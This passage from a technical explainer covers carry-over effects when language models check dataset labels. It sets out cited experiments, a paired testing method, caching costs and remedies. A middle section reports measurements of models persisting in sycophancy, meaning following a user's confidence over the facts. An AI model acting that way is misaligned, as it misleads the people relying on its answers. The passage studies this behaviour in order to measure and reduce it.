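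In one request, a guest asked Airbnb for a refund because the hot water ran out after about ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs when it was shown no past cases. It never approved the request when shown three past cases with weaker complaints marked DENY, and always approved it when those same cases were marked APPROVE.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When those cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek always approved the request beside weaker complaints and never approved it beside stronger ones, such as having no running water at all. The other cases also changed its explanation to match the verdict. DeepSeek described the shower as an advertised amenity that didn't work in one reply and as a minor inconvenience in another. Both explanations cite the policy and sound reasonable.

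The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 requests. With no past cases, it approved 51.5%.

| Decisions on the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 39.1 points on average. Changing the facts from deniable to approvable, with no decisions shown, lowered it by 23.8 points.

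In *AMEL*, the earlier answers were always correct. In the matching conditions here, DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests after approvable cases marked APPROVE and 32.1% after deniable cases marked DENY. The difference is only 8 points because the two effects mostly cancel. Both rates are below 51.5%, so DeepSeek approved fewer requests after correct decisions of either kind.

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points, with an asterisk where the 95% interval includes zero.

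| Model | Decisions changed from DENY to APPROVE | Facts changed from deniable to approvable |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −19.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −27.2 |

The pull towards earlier decisions was weak or absent in the largest Claude and GPT models, but all the models showed contrast with the earlier facts. If the two effects add up, correct past decisions would move Opus and Sol away from those decisions by more than 20 points, and Haiku and Luna slightly towards them. This estimate is rough, since adding the effects for DeepSeek gives 15 points instead of the observed 8. Still, such differences between models could explain why the *AMEL* results have no consistent direction across 12 models.

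Solved examples also made the leading models less accurate on these close calls. In one test, the models saw past cases chosen by keyword search, along with the correct decisions. Agreement with a panel of three people was 19.7 points lower for Opus and 15.4 points lower for Sol than when they saw no past cases. The policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, so the panel's answers are reasonable but not certain.

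The past cases were unusually similar to the new request. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the past decisions fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of contrast with the cases' facts was still 16.7 points. In most labelling runs, earlier posts are more like the cases from a different request than near-copies of the new post, so contrast with their content may matter more than a pull towards their verdicts. For example, after several tweets that plainly report a positive test, a checker might read a vaguer report as no diagnosis and reject a correct label 1.

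But health posts can also be very similar, and then the earlier decisions matter more. The suspected cause of the COVID rejections is an earlier COVID post with label 0, and the closest match to that is an approvable case marked DENY. Such cases lowered DeepSeek's approval rate to 6.4%, compared with 34.6% when the same cases were shown without decisions. A wrong label on a similar earlier item can therefore be harmful, but this result comes from close calls, and "I am diagnosed with COVID" is a very clear post.

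Yao and colleagues also varied how the past cases reached DeepSeek. The effect of the decisions in those cases was between 41 and 46 points whether the cases came from the user, a search tool or the model's own earlier message. On a second set of requests, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect from 55 to 37.5 points.

### Changing one earlier word

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of a single earlier answer by asking 22 open models two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer for the model, as either "Yes" or "No", and measured the second. The two versions of each conversation were otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer must come from that one word.

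The measure is called coupling:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after "No",

where the log-odds are log(P(yes) / P(no)). Positive coupling is assimilation and negative coupling is contrast. If the probability of "yes" is 50% after "No", a coupling of 1 means it is about 73% after "Yes".

The direction of the effect depended on the two questions. The effect is partly reasonable, because saying that chess is a sport is evidence about whether it is physically demanding. A verdict on one person's post is usually no evidence about another's, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to label checking.

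The internal measurements are more relevant. Answering "Yes" rather than "No" left a similar trace in a model's internal activity whatever the topic, and removing that trace eliminated at least 83% of the coupling in every model. But the trace affected models' next answers differently. Armstrong pushed the internal activity towards "Yes" and checked whether the next answer moved towards "No". It did for at most 21% of questions in three models trained only to continue text, and for 14% to 49% in the chat versions of those models. It did for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later chat version of one of the three.

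In that last model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the response of the attention heads that read the earlier answer. The same earlier verdict could therefore shift later verdicts toward it (assimilation) under one system prompt and away from it (contrast) under another. Someone who measures carry-over in a label checker would need to measure it again after rewriting the prompt or changing the model.

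## Whether one wrong answer makes the next more likely

All the earlier answers in *AMEL* were correct, so that experiment can't show whether one mistake leads to another. In long conversations, wrong answers tend to follow wrong answers, but a run of hard questions would produce the same pattern. Experiments can avoid this problem by planting errors in the history, and planted errors led to further errors in models that answered immediately. Some reasoning models were unaffected by them on a simple addition task, but models from the same family did much worse after seeing a failed attempt at the problem they had to solve.

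### The chance of staying in the same state

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) treated each turn of a conversation as showing a behaviour or not, and counted how often each state followed the other. The behaviours were false answers to factual questions, refusals, and sycophancy, here meaning following the user's confidence instead of the facts.

The same method works for a label checker, whose two states are rejecting a label and accepting one. The table gives the probability that a hypothetical checker rejects or accepts a label, given its previous verdict.

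| | Next label rejected | Next label accepted |
|---|---|---|
| After a rejection | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| After an acceptance | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Statisticians call this table a transition matrix. Its trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, 0.32 + 0.83 = 1.15. If the previous verdict made no difference, the two rows would be identical. With p as the probability of a rejection, the trace would then be

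p + (1 − p) = 1.

This checker rejects 20% of labels overall, so both rows would read 0.20 and 0.80.

A trace above 1 means that verdicts tend to repeat, and a trace below 1 means that they tend to alternate. Gemini's verdicts on the batches of research proposals, for example, have a trace of 0.666 + 0.270 = 0.94. The distance from 1 is the gap between the two rows:

trace − 1 = P(rejection | rejection) − P(rejection | acceptance),

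which is 0.32 − 0.17 = 0.15 for the invented checker.

Simhi and colleagues ran 100 conversations of 20 turns with each of three open models on each of six question sets. The trace, which is 1 when the previous answer makes no difference to the next, averaged 1.12 and 1.13 on the two sets of factual questions, 1.14 and 1.33 on the two for sycophancy, and 1.57 and 1.59 on the two for refusals. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the models answered falsely 44% of the time after a false answer and 32% after a true one. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should decline, they refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% otherwise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces of 1.02 to 1.14 on the factual questions.

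Even if earlier errors caused the whole gap on factual questions, a gap of that size would do little harm to a good label checker, because rare errors seldom have another error just before them. Suppose a checker falsely rejects 4% of correct labels after accepting one and 16% after falsely rejecting one. In a long run of correct labels, its overall false-rejection rate p satisfies

p = 0.16p + 0.04(1 − p),

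so p is 0.04/0.88, or about 4.5%. With a gap as large as the one for refusals, it would be about 9.5%.

### Angles between internal states

Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of this persistence inside the three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the first token of every answer. For each behaviour, they averaged these numbers separately over the turns that showed it and the turns that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for false answers and 34 to 67 degrees for refusals.

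Larger angles tended to occur with higher traces. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the combinations identically. Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", in which a large gap between the two states makes it harder for the model to leave the one it is in.

The correlation is weak evidence for a trap. Much of it could come from differences between the behaviours, since refusals have large angles and high traces while false answers have small angles and low traces. The angle may also partly reflect wording, because a refusal often opens with "I'm sorry" while a false answer opens much like a true one. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same but most of the traces fell close to 1, so a large angle is not enough to keep a model in one state.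 They acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

### Runs of hard questions

Simhi and colleagues made the conversations coherent by starting from a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar one left. Neighbouring questions were therefore alike, and probably often equally hard. Similar requests also usually deserve the same response, so a model that judged each request separately would still refuse several in a row.

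Differences in difficulty can produce the invented checker's trace almost exactly. Suppose a file has 500 hard posts followed by 500 easy ones, and a checker sees each post in a fresh context. It rejects 35% of the labels on hard posts and 5% of those on easy ones. Seven in eight rejections come from the hard half, so the chance of another rejection straight after one is

7/8 × 0.35 + 1/8 × 0.05 = 0.31.

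After an acceptance the chance is 0.17. The trace is 1.14, although no verdict could have affected another.

The same problem arises with real conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five models threads of questions that patients had asked doctors on Reddit. The models were 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely to answer wrongly after a wrong answer. But one patient's questions usually concern the same illness, and an unusual illness can make all of them hard.

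Simhi and colleagues ran two tests that bear on this explanation. In one, they shuffled the questions. In the other, they used only Llama-3.1-8B and cut each set to 200 questions, so that the same question came up in several conversations. They compared Llama's answers to each question after a turn with the behaviour and after a turn without it. The table shows the trace in each case.

| Behaviour and question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same questions (Llama only) |
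|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude from the shuffled conversations that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. That may be true, but shuffling also separates questions of similar difficulty, which would weaken the measured link between false answers even without carry-over. In the shuffled conversations, a false answer barely raised the chance of a false answer to an unrelated question.

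The same-question test is a better control, and it leaves about a quarter of the original gap for false answers. Even that remainder may be chance, because the published percentages fit samples as small as 37 questions for TriviaQA and 117 for Natural Questions. With samples that small, the remaining gaps would be one question for TriviaQA and four for Natural Questions. The gaps for sycophancy and for one set of refusals are larger, so some of the persistence in those behaviors is probably real.

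This control isn't complete either. Wrong answers were not assigned at random, so something earlier in the conversation could have caused both the previous error and the next one. Neighbouring questions are also less alike in a set of 200 than in a set of thousands, which would weaken any carry-over that depends on similarity.

Earlier turns did change some of Llama's answers. When similar questions followed one another, Llama gave both true and false answers to between 9% and 14% of the factual questions that came up more than once. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the share was 9% to 10%. Earlier turns can thus alter an answer even where errors don't cluster, so a trace of 1 doesn't rule out carry-over.

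### Errors planted in the history

When experimenters plant errors, they decide where the errors go, so the errors are unrelated to how hard the next question is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted errors in a simple addition task. The prompt listed words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong answers. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from the history did not count as a new error.

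Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect when the history was error-free but less accurate when it contained planted errors, so a long context alone can't explain their mistakes.

Qwen3 models that think before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the context. The program also removed the thinking from previous turns, which left less of the old material in the context. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not protect them, but in that test their earlier reasoning, including planted mistakes, stayed in the context.

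In the adding task, a model needs the previous total to work out the next one, but a label checker can judge a post without looking at its previous verdict. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used questions that did not depend on one another. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using only questions that each model had answered correctly six times out of six. Before each question, they placed three other randomly chosen questions with wrong answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H.

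The models then got 11% to 18% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with 4% to 5% after a prompt that asked for factual answers. On Natural Questions, they got 16% to 24% wrong, compared with 8% to 12% after the factual prompt. The factual prompt had one solved example instead of three, so the wrong answers may not account for the whole difference.

These results seem to conflict with those from the shuffled conversations, where false answers to unrelated questions had almost no effect. But the planted errors came three in a row. The model could also easily recognise "Helium" as a mistake, and it may treat a series of obvious mistakes as a sign that it should give wrong answers. A model's own mistakes usually look correct to it. If this explanation is right, planted errors overstate how much a checker's own false rejections harm its later verdicts.

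Removing a model's own earlier replies is a more direct way to measure their effect. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 2,973 conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages and had the model write its last answer again. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.027. The replacement removed good replies along with bad ones, so this small average change could be the result of larger gains and losses that partly cancelled out.

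### Failed attempts at the same problem

An earlier error does much more harm if it is about the same question the model is answering. In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), the conversation history contained a wrong answer from the model, and the user asked the same question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did up to 38% worse on spatial reasoning and 40% worse on coding with the wrong answer in context. This is closer to anchoring than to carry-over between items. It would matter for a label checker asked to recheck a verdict in the same conversation.

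Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to check each attempt before solving the problem. With one failed attempt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 65% to 41%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points on any of four such sets, and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most 4. In tests on open models, accuracy still fell sharply on most tasks when the models were told that the attempt was wrong.

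Qwen3 models with thinking were also the ones unaffected by planted errors in the adding task. A model may reuse ideas from a failed solution, but a wrong total from many turns ago doesn't help with the next addition. Checking a new post is more like the addition in this respect, so a reasoning model is probably less likely to repeat an earlier false rejection than a model that answers immediately.

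GPT-3.5 gave its verdict on each COVID post before writing any reasoning. If its earlier replies were in the context, one false rejection could have made later ones more likely, but something else must have caused the first.

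## Testing a label-checking run for carry-over and reducing it

One can test for carry-over by judging the same posts with and without a history of earlier verdicts and comparing the results post by post. The test also needs a second run without a history, because a model's verdicts vary even when the prompt stays the same. The most reliable remedy is a fresh context for every post. At current prices for cached prompts, that costs roughly 20% to 50% more than judging posts in batches.

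### Running the test

1. Take at least 400 posts that people have labelled and that the classifier labelled correctly. Every rejection is then a false rejection. (A separate set of mislabelled posts shows whether a history also changes how many errors the checker finds.)
2. Have the checker judge each post in a fresh context.
3. Write two histories for each post from other labelled posts. In the accept-heavy history, nine of ten verdicts are acceptances, and in the reject-heavy one, nine of ten are rejections.
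4. Judge each post after each history, in separate calls, so that one test post never comes before another.
5. Judge each post in a fresh context again.
6. Mix the calls for all four conditions together. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change then affects every condition equally.

The two histories can contain the same posts. If there are only two labels, one history can show each post with its correct label and an acceptance, and the other can show it with the wrong label and a rejection. All the earlier verdicts are then correct in both histories, and the posts' content can't explain a difference in the verdicts that follow. Each label should be correct for half of the posts, so that both labels appear equally often in each history.

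The histories should be as long as those in the real run. Temkit found almost no average difference between 5 and 50 turns, but in a closer test of Llama 3.2 3B on code review, the probability of "yes" was 4 to 13 percentage points higher after 50 turns than after 5.

The repeated fresh run measures random variation, which can be large. When Temkit's models judged an item alone ten times, an average of 96.9% of the answers agreed with the majority. At that rate, two identical runs over 400 posts could differ on up to about 24 verdicts. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the program always pick the most likely token, doesn't remove the variation. When Camuffo and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the same two business plans 100 times, its probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and they report that this range persisted at temperature 0.

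### Comparing the verdicts in pairs

Suppose the checker gives these results on 400 correctly labelled posts:

| Compared with the first fresh run | Accept to reject | Reject to accept |
|---|---|---|
| After an accept-heavy history | 22 | 8 |
| Second fresh run | 9 | 7 |

McNemar's test uses only the posts whose verdict changed. If the history has no effect, a change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

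(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5,

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives 0.016, and the exact version is the better choice when few verdicts change. The false-rejection rate rose by 14/400, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 6.2. Since the history was mostly acceptances, this is a contrast effect.

The second fresh run is needed to estimate how many of the 30 changed verdicts were due to the history. Sixteen verdicts changed between the two fresh runs, so about half of the 30 would probably have changed anyway. These random changes were almost evenly split between the two directions, so they have little effect on the 3.5-point shift.

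If the second fresh run had changed 19 verdicts to reject and 7 to accept, the 22 to 8 split would no longer be evidence of carry-over. The later calls would have been stricter even without a history, most likely because something changed between the runs, such as the provider's model.

The second fresh run can also reveal carry-over that cancels out. If a history moves 15 verdicts in each direction, McNemar's statistic is 0. Each post has three verdicts, two from fresh runs and one after the history, and if they are not all the same, one differs from the other two. Without carry-over, this would be the verdict after the history about a third of the time. Suppose the three verdicts are not all the same on 37 posts in the example, and the one after the history differs from the other two on 21 of them. Without carry-over, the expected number is about 12, and the probability of 21 or more is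 0.003.

The reject-heavy history needs the same comparison. If the checker rejects fewer posts after the reject-heavy history and more after the accept-heavy one, it is contrasting new posts with earlier verdicts. If it rejects more posts after both, the presence of a history matters more than the verdicts in it.

A sample of 400 is too small for some effects that matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a net shift d at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

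n = 7.8 × s / d²

posts, where s is the share of verdicts that change in either direction. With s at 7.5%, detecting a shift of 2 percentage points takes about 1,500 posts. A rise of that size, from 4% to 6%, was enough to turn the gain from automatic flipping into a loss in the earlier example.

The same comparison can test the other routes. The tester hides the classifier's label, replaces the worked examples or rewords the instructions instead of changing the history, and again repeats the original condition.

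### A run that is already finished

If nobody can repeat the run, its log still contains each verdict and the one before it. A logistic regression estimates how the odds of a rejection depend on the previous verdict:

log-odds(rejection) = a + b × (previous label rejected) + c × (this label is wrong) + d × (true label is 1) + g × difficulty.

The three terms in brackets each equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A rejection multiplies the odds of a rejection on the next post by e^b, so b is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. Only a random sample of the posts needs human labels, because the log already contains the verdict preceding each one.

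Difficulty is the hardest part to measure, but the classifier's confidence or disagreement between human annotators could serve as a measure. In the file of 500 hard posts followed by 500 easy ones, a regression that leaves out difficulty would find that a rejection multiplies the odds of another by about 2.2, even though the checker judged every post in a fresh context. Adding a term for the hard half would bring the estimate to about 1. The trace has the same weakness as the first regression because it does not account for difficulty either.

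Even with these controls, the regression can't rule out that neighbouring posts resemble each other in some way nobody measured. It also can't easily separate the effect of an earlier verdict from the effect of the post that led to it. If having any history makes the checker stricter, b won't show it, because nearly every post in the log has a history.

Breaks in the run can help distinguish carry-over from the effect of similar posts being next to each other. If the program started a new conversation every 50 posts, the last post of one conversation and the first post of the next are neighbours in the file, but the earlier verdict was not in the later post's context. If neighbouring verdicts are linked as strongly across these breaks as within conversations, the link comes from similar posts, not from carry-over. When the posts were also in random order, comparing the first post of each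 conversation with later ones shows whether having any history changes the rejection rate. Both comparisons need many conversations, since each supplies only one first post.

Random order also makes the regression more trustworthy, because neighbouring posts are then no more alike than distant ones. Shuffling the file before a run is worthwhile even if no one plans to test the run for carry-over.

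### What fresh contexts cost

The main drawback of fresh contexts has been the cost of sending the same instructions with every post. Providers' current rules allow prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has already processed, across separate calls. Temkit recommends fresh contexts for important decisions but warns that they rule out caching, which is not true under the current rules.

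With caching, the provider stores the model's internal state for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so its state for the instructions doesn't depend on the post that follows, and reusing that state doesn't bring any earlier post into the context.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model meant for tasks such as classification, at $0.10 per million tokens for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol, a stronger model, at $2 per million tokens for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output. Writing text to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input for both models.

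The table applies these prices to 100,000 posts, assuming 1,500 tokens of instructions and worked examples, 60 tokens per post and 50 tokens per reply.

| Arrangement | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts, no caching | $18.10 | $362 |
| Fresh contexts, instructions cached | $4.60 | $77 |
| Batches of 25, no caching | $3.70 | $74 |
| Batches of 25, instructions cached | $3.20 | $63 |
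| Conversations of 50 posts, history cached | $8.00 | $119 |

Without caching, batches of 25 save 80%, in line with the estimate by Pipal and colleagues. With caching, they save only 31% with Haiku and 19% with Sol. Running conversations add carry-over and also cost more than fresh contexts, because the program has to resend all the earlier posts and replies with every new post.

Output costs the same in each arrangement. If the checker writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, that adds $15 with Haiku and $300 with Sol, and the difference between batches and fresh contexts becomes a small part of the bill. For work that can wait, Anthropic's *Pricing* offers half price on requests submitted together for later processing, and this discount combines with caching. (These requests stay separate, so the model doesn't see several posts at once.)

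A mistake in the set-up can easily cancel the saving. With Anthropic's models, the marker that ends the cached text has to come right after the fixed instructions. The automatic setting puts it at the end of the whole prompt. Because the prompt changes with every post, each request is then charged for writing to the cache and none reads from it. When requests run in parallel, the program should wait for the first response to start before it sends the rest. The cached text must be at least 512 tokens long for Haiku 5.5 and 1,024 for OpenAI's Sol.

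At these prices, the paired test costs less than $2 with Haiku for 1,500 posts in all four conditions with ten-turn histories, but the human labels will cost far more.

A fresh context still contains the attached label and the worked examples, which need separate remedies, such as calibration or hiding the label.

The wording of the instructions still matters when each post is checked in a fresh context. Camuffo and colleagues asked which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, using five wordings with the same intended meaning. Reordering the clauses of the question moved the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other wordings. They used only one pair of plans, so the size of the effect may be different in label checking. But every post gets the same wording, so any bias it causes affects the whole run.

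### Checking only uncertain labels

Sending only the classifier's low-confidence labels to the checker leaves fewer correct labels for it to reject. Jiang and colleagues also reduced the number of checks with their one-class fix, but they chose which labels to check by class rather than by how likely each label was to be wrong.

The best evidence for a confidence cut-off comes from Khademi and colleagues, whose system used GPT-4's answer when the classifier's confidence was below 0.9. On the 389 validation tweets, their scores imply these numbers of errors:

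| Method | False positives | Missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-4 alone | 37 | 6 | 43 |
| Classifier, with GPT-4 on uncertain tweets | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The improvement in F1 from 0.938 to 0.956 therefore comes from a net gain of five tweets. On the competition's hidden test tweets, the combined system had an F1 of 0.927, compared with a median of 0.901 for all entries. Khademi and colleagues don't give the classifier's own score on those tweets, so the test result doesn't show how much GPT-4 contributed. They also report results for only one cut-off.

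The break-even rule for automatic flipping shows where a cut-off should be. Checking a group of labels helps if

e > f / (r + f),

where e is now the share of wrong labels in that group, and r and f are again the shares of wrong and right labels that the checker rejects. For a checker with r at 90% and f at 10%, e has to be above 10%. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, labels with a confidence of 0.9 are wrong 10% of the time, so 0.9 is the right cut-off for this checker. With f at 4%, the cut-off rises to about 0.96.

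The classifier's confidence may not match its accuracy, so the cut-off should come from error rates at each confidence level in a labelled sample. The values of r and f should come from the uncertain posts in that sample, because the checker may also make more errors on those posts. A cut-off also leaves uncorrected every error the classifier made with high confidence.

A cut-off doesn't prevent carry-over and could make it worse, because the posts that remain are harder, and earlier verdicts shifted Temkit's models more on items where the models' answers varied. There are also fewer posts left, so using fresh contexts costs less. Temkit suggests reserving fresh contexts for uncertain items when a project can't afford them for every item, but at current prices few projects should face that limit.

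### Requiring a quotation

The prompt requires the checker to copy the words from the post that support its verdict. A program then searches for those words in the post, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and quotation marks. If it doesn't find them, it keeps the original label or passes the post to a person. This catches quotations that aren't in the post, but the program can't judge whether the explanation is true.

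Requiring a quote works best when a rejection depends on something in the post. To reject label 0 on "Finally got my social anxiety diagnosis last spring", the checker can quote "my social anxiety diagnosis". To reject label 1, it has to argue that a diagnosis is missing, and it can't quote missing words. The prompt could ask for the closest passage and a reason why that passage isn't enough, but a program can verify only the passage.

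A false explanation can also contain a real quotation. GPT-3.5 could have quoted "I am diagnosed with COVID" correctly and still finished with "1 = 1 is False". To catch that reply, the program would need to compare the label the explanation supports with the attached label. In the study where models judged whether a person or a machine had written a text, hallucinations made up only 10% to 19% of the faulty explanations for wrong verdicts, and most of the others relied on weak evidence that was in the text.

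Camuffo and colleagues recommend linking each piece of evidence the model extracts to an exact passage, and withholding a label if the model finds no evidence. Repo2Label, a system that writes privacy labels for apps from their source code, already gives a reference with each answer (Si, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *A Solution toward Transparent and Practical AI Regulation*). Its F1 of 0.84 is for the whole system, so it doesn't show whether the references improve accuracy.

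None of the experiments described so far measured how many false rejections quotation matching prevents, but the labelled sample from the paired test can provide an estimate. The check is of little use if quotations fail to match about as often for justified rejections as for false ones.

### Several orders and a vote

If posts have to share a prompt, the program can judge each batch several times in different random orders and take the majority verdict on each post. If a checker falsely rejects a certain post in 10% of orders, the majority verdict from five independent orders will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if it falsely rejects the post in 60% of orders, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time. Voting makes verdicts more stable, but more accurate only where the checker is usually right. Like averaging, it can't correct a bias present in every order.

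The most direct evidence comes from Korikov and colleagues, who found that averaging over 15 reshuffled batches improved GPT-4o's scores for legal passages. That was a scoring task, and the label-checking experiments described here didn't include a vote over reordered batches. For single labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend a majority vote over at least three wordings of the prompt, with ten replies to each. Their fuller version uses three to five wordings, with 20 replies to each from two models, or 120 to 200 replies per text. Varying the wording also averages out some of the bias from the instructions, which reordering doesn't reduce.

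Reordering is hard to justify on cost. In the price example, five runs in batches of 25 would cost about $16 with Haiku and $313 with Sol, compared with $4.60 and $77 for one run with fresh contexts. Even two batched runs would cost more than one fresh run. Reordering is more useful for diagnosing a batched run, because posts whose verdict changes with the order are good candidates for a fresh context or a human reviewer.

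### Human review of rejections

A person who reads every rejected label can stop false rejections from reaching the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, a perfect reviewer would raise accuracy from 95% to 99.5%. If the reviewer believed the explanations for one in five of the 95 false rejections, 19 correct labels would become wrong and accuracy would be 97.6%. The reviewer would have to accept nearly half of the false rejections before checking lowered accuracy. A checker that is much too inaccurate for automatic flipping can therefore still improve the labels when a person reviews its rejections.

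The reviewer should label the post before seeing the classifier's label, the verdict or the explanation. Otherwise the label can anchor the reviewer, as it can a model, and a confident false explanation may persuade them. Mixing in some accepted posts also helps, because the reviewer then can't assume that every post has a wrong label. Nahum and colleagues hid both labels from their reviewers when they checked disagreements between models and datasets. Neither they nor the other label-checking studies described here compared this with showing the labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

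Reviewing rejections does not catch the errors that the checker accepted. In the example, 5 of the 860 accepted labels are wrong. A random sample of 100 accepted posts would contain 0.6 of these errors on average, so it would probably include none.

### Tests and remedies for each route

The table includes the instructions as well as the four routes, because they stay in the prompt in every fresh context.

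| Route | Test | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached label | Judge the same posts with the label shown and hidden | Hide the label and act only on confident disagreements | Errors that the checker and the classifier share |
| Worked examples | Replace them with others that illustrate the same rules, or change their mix of verdicts | Choose the mix on labelled posts, and use a reply format that suits both verdicts | Effects of the particular examples; a mix that prevents false rejections may miss more errors |
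| Other posts in a batch | Judge the same posts alone and with different neighbours | Fresh contexts, or several orders and a vote | With voting, any bias present in every order |
| Earlier turns of a conversation | Compare fresh verdicts with verdicts after accept-heavy and reject-heavy histories | Fresh contexts | The model's own bias towards a label or verdict |
| Wording of the instructions | Reword them without changing the rules | Vote over several wordings | Any bias that all the wordings share |
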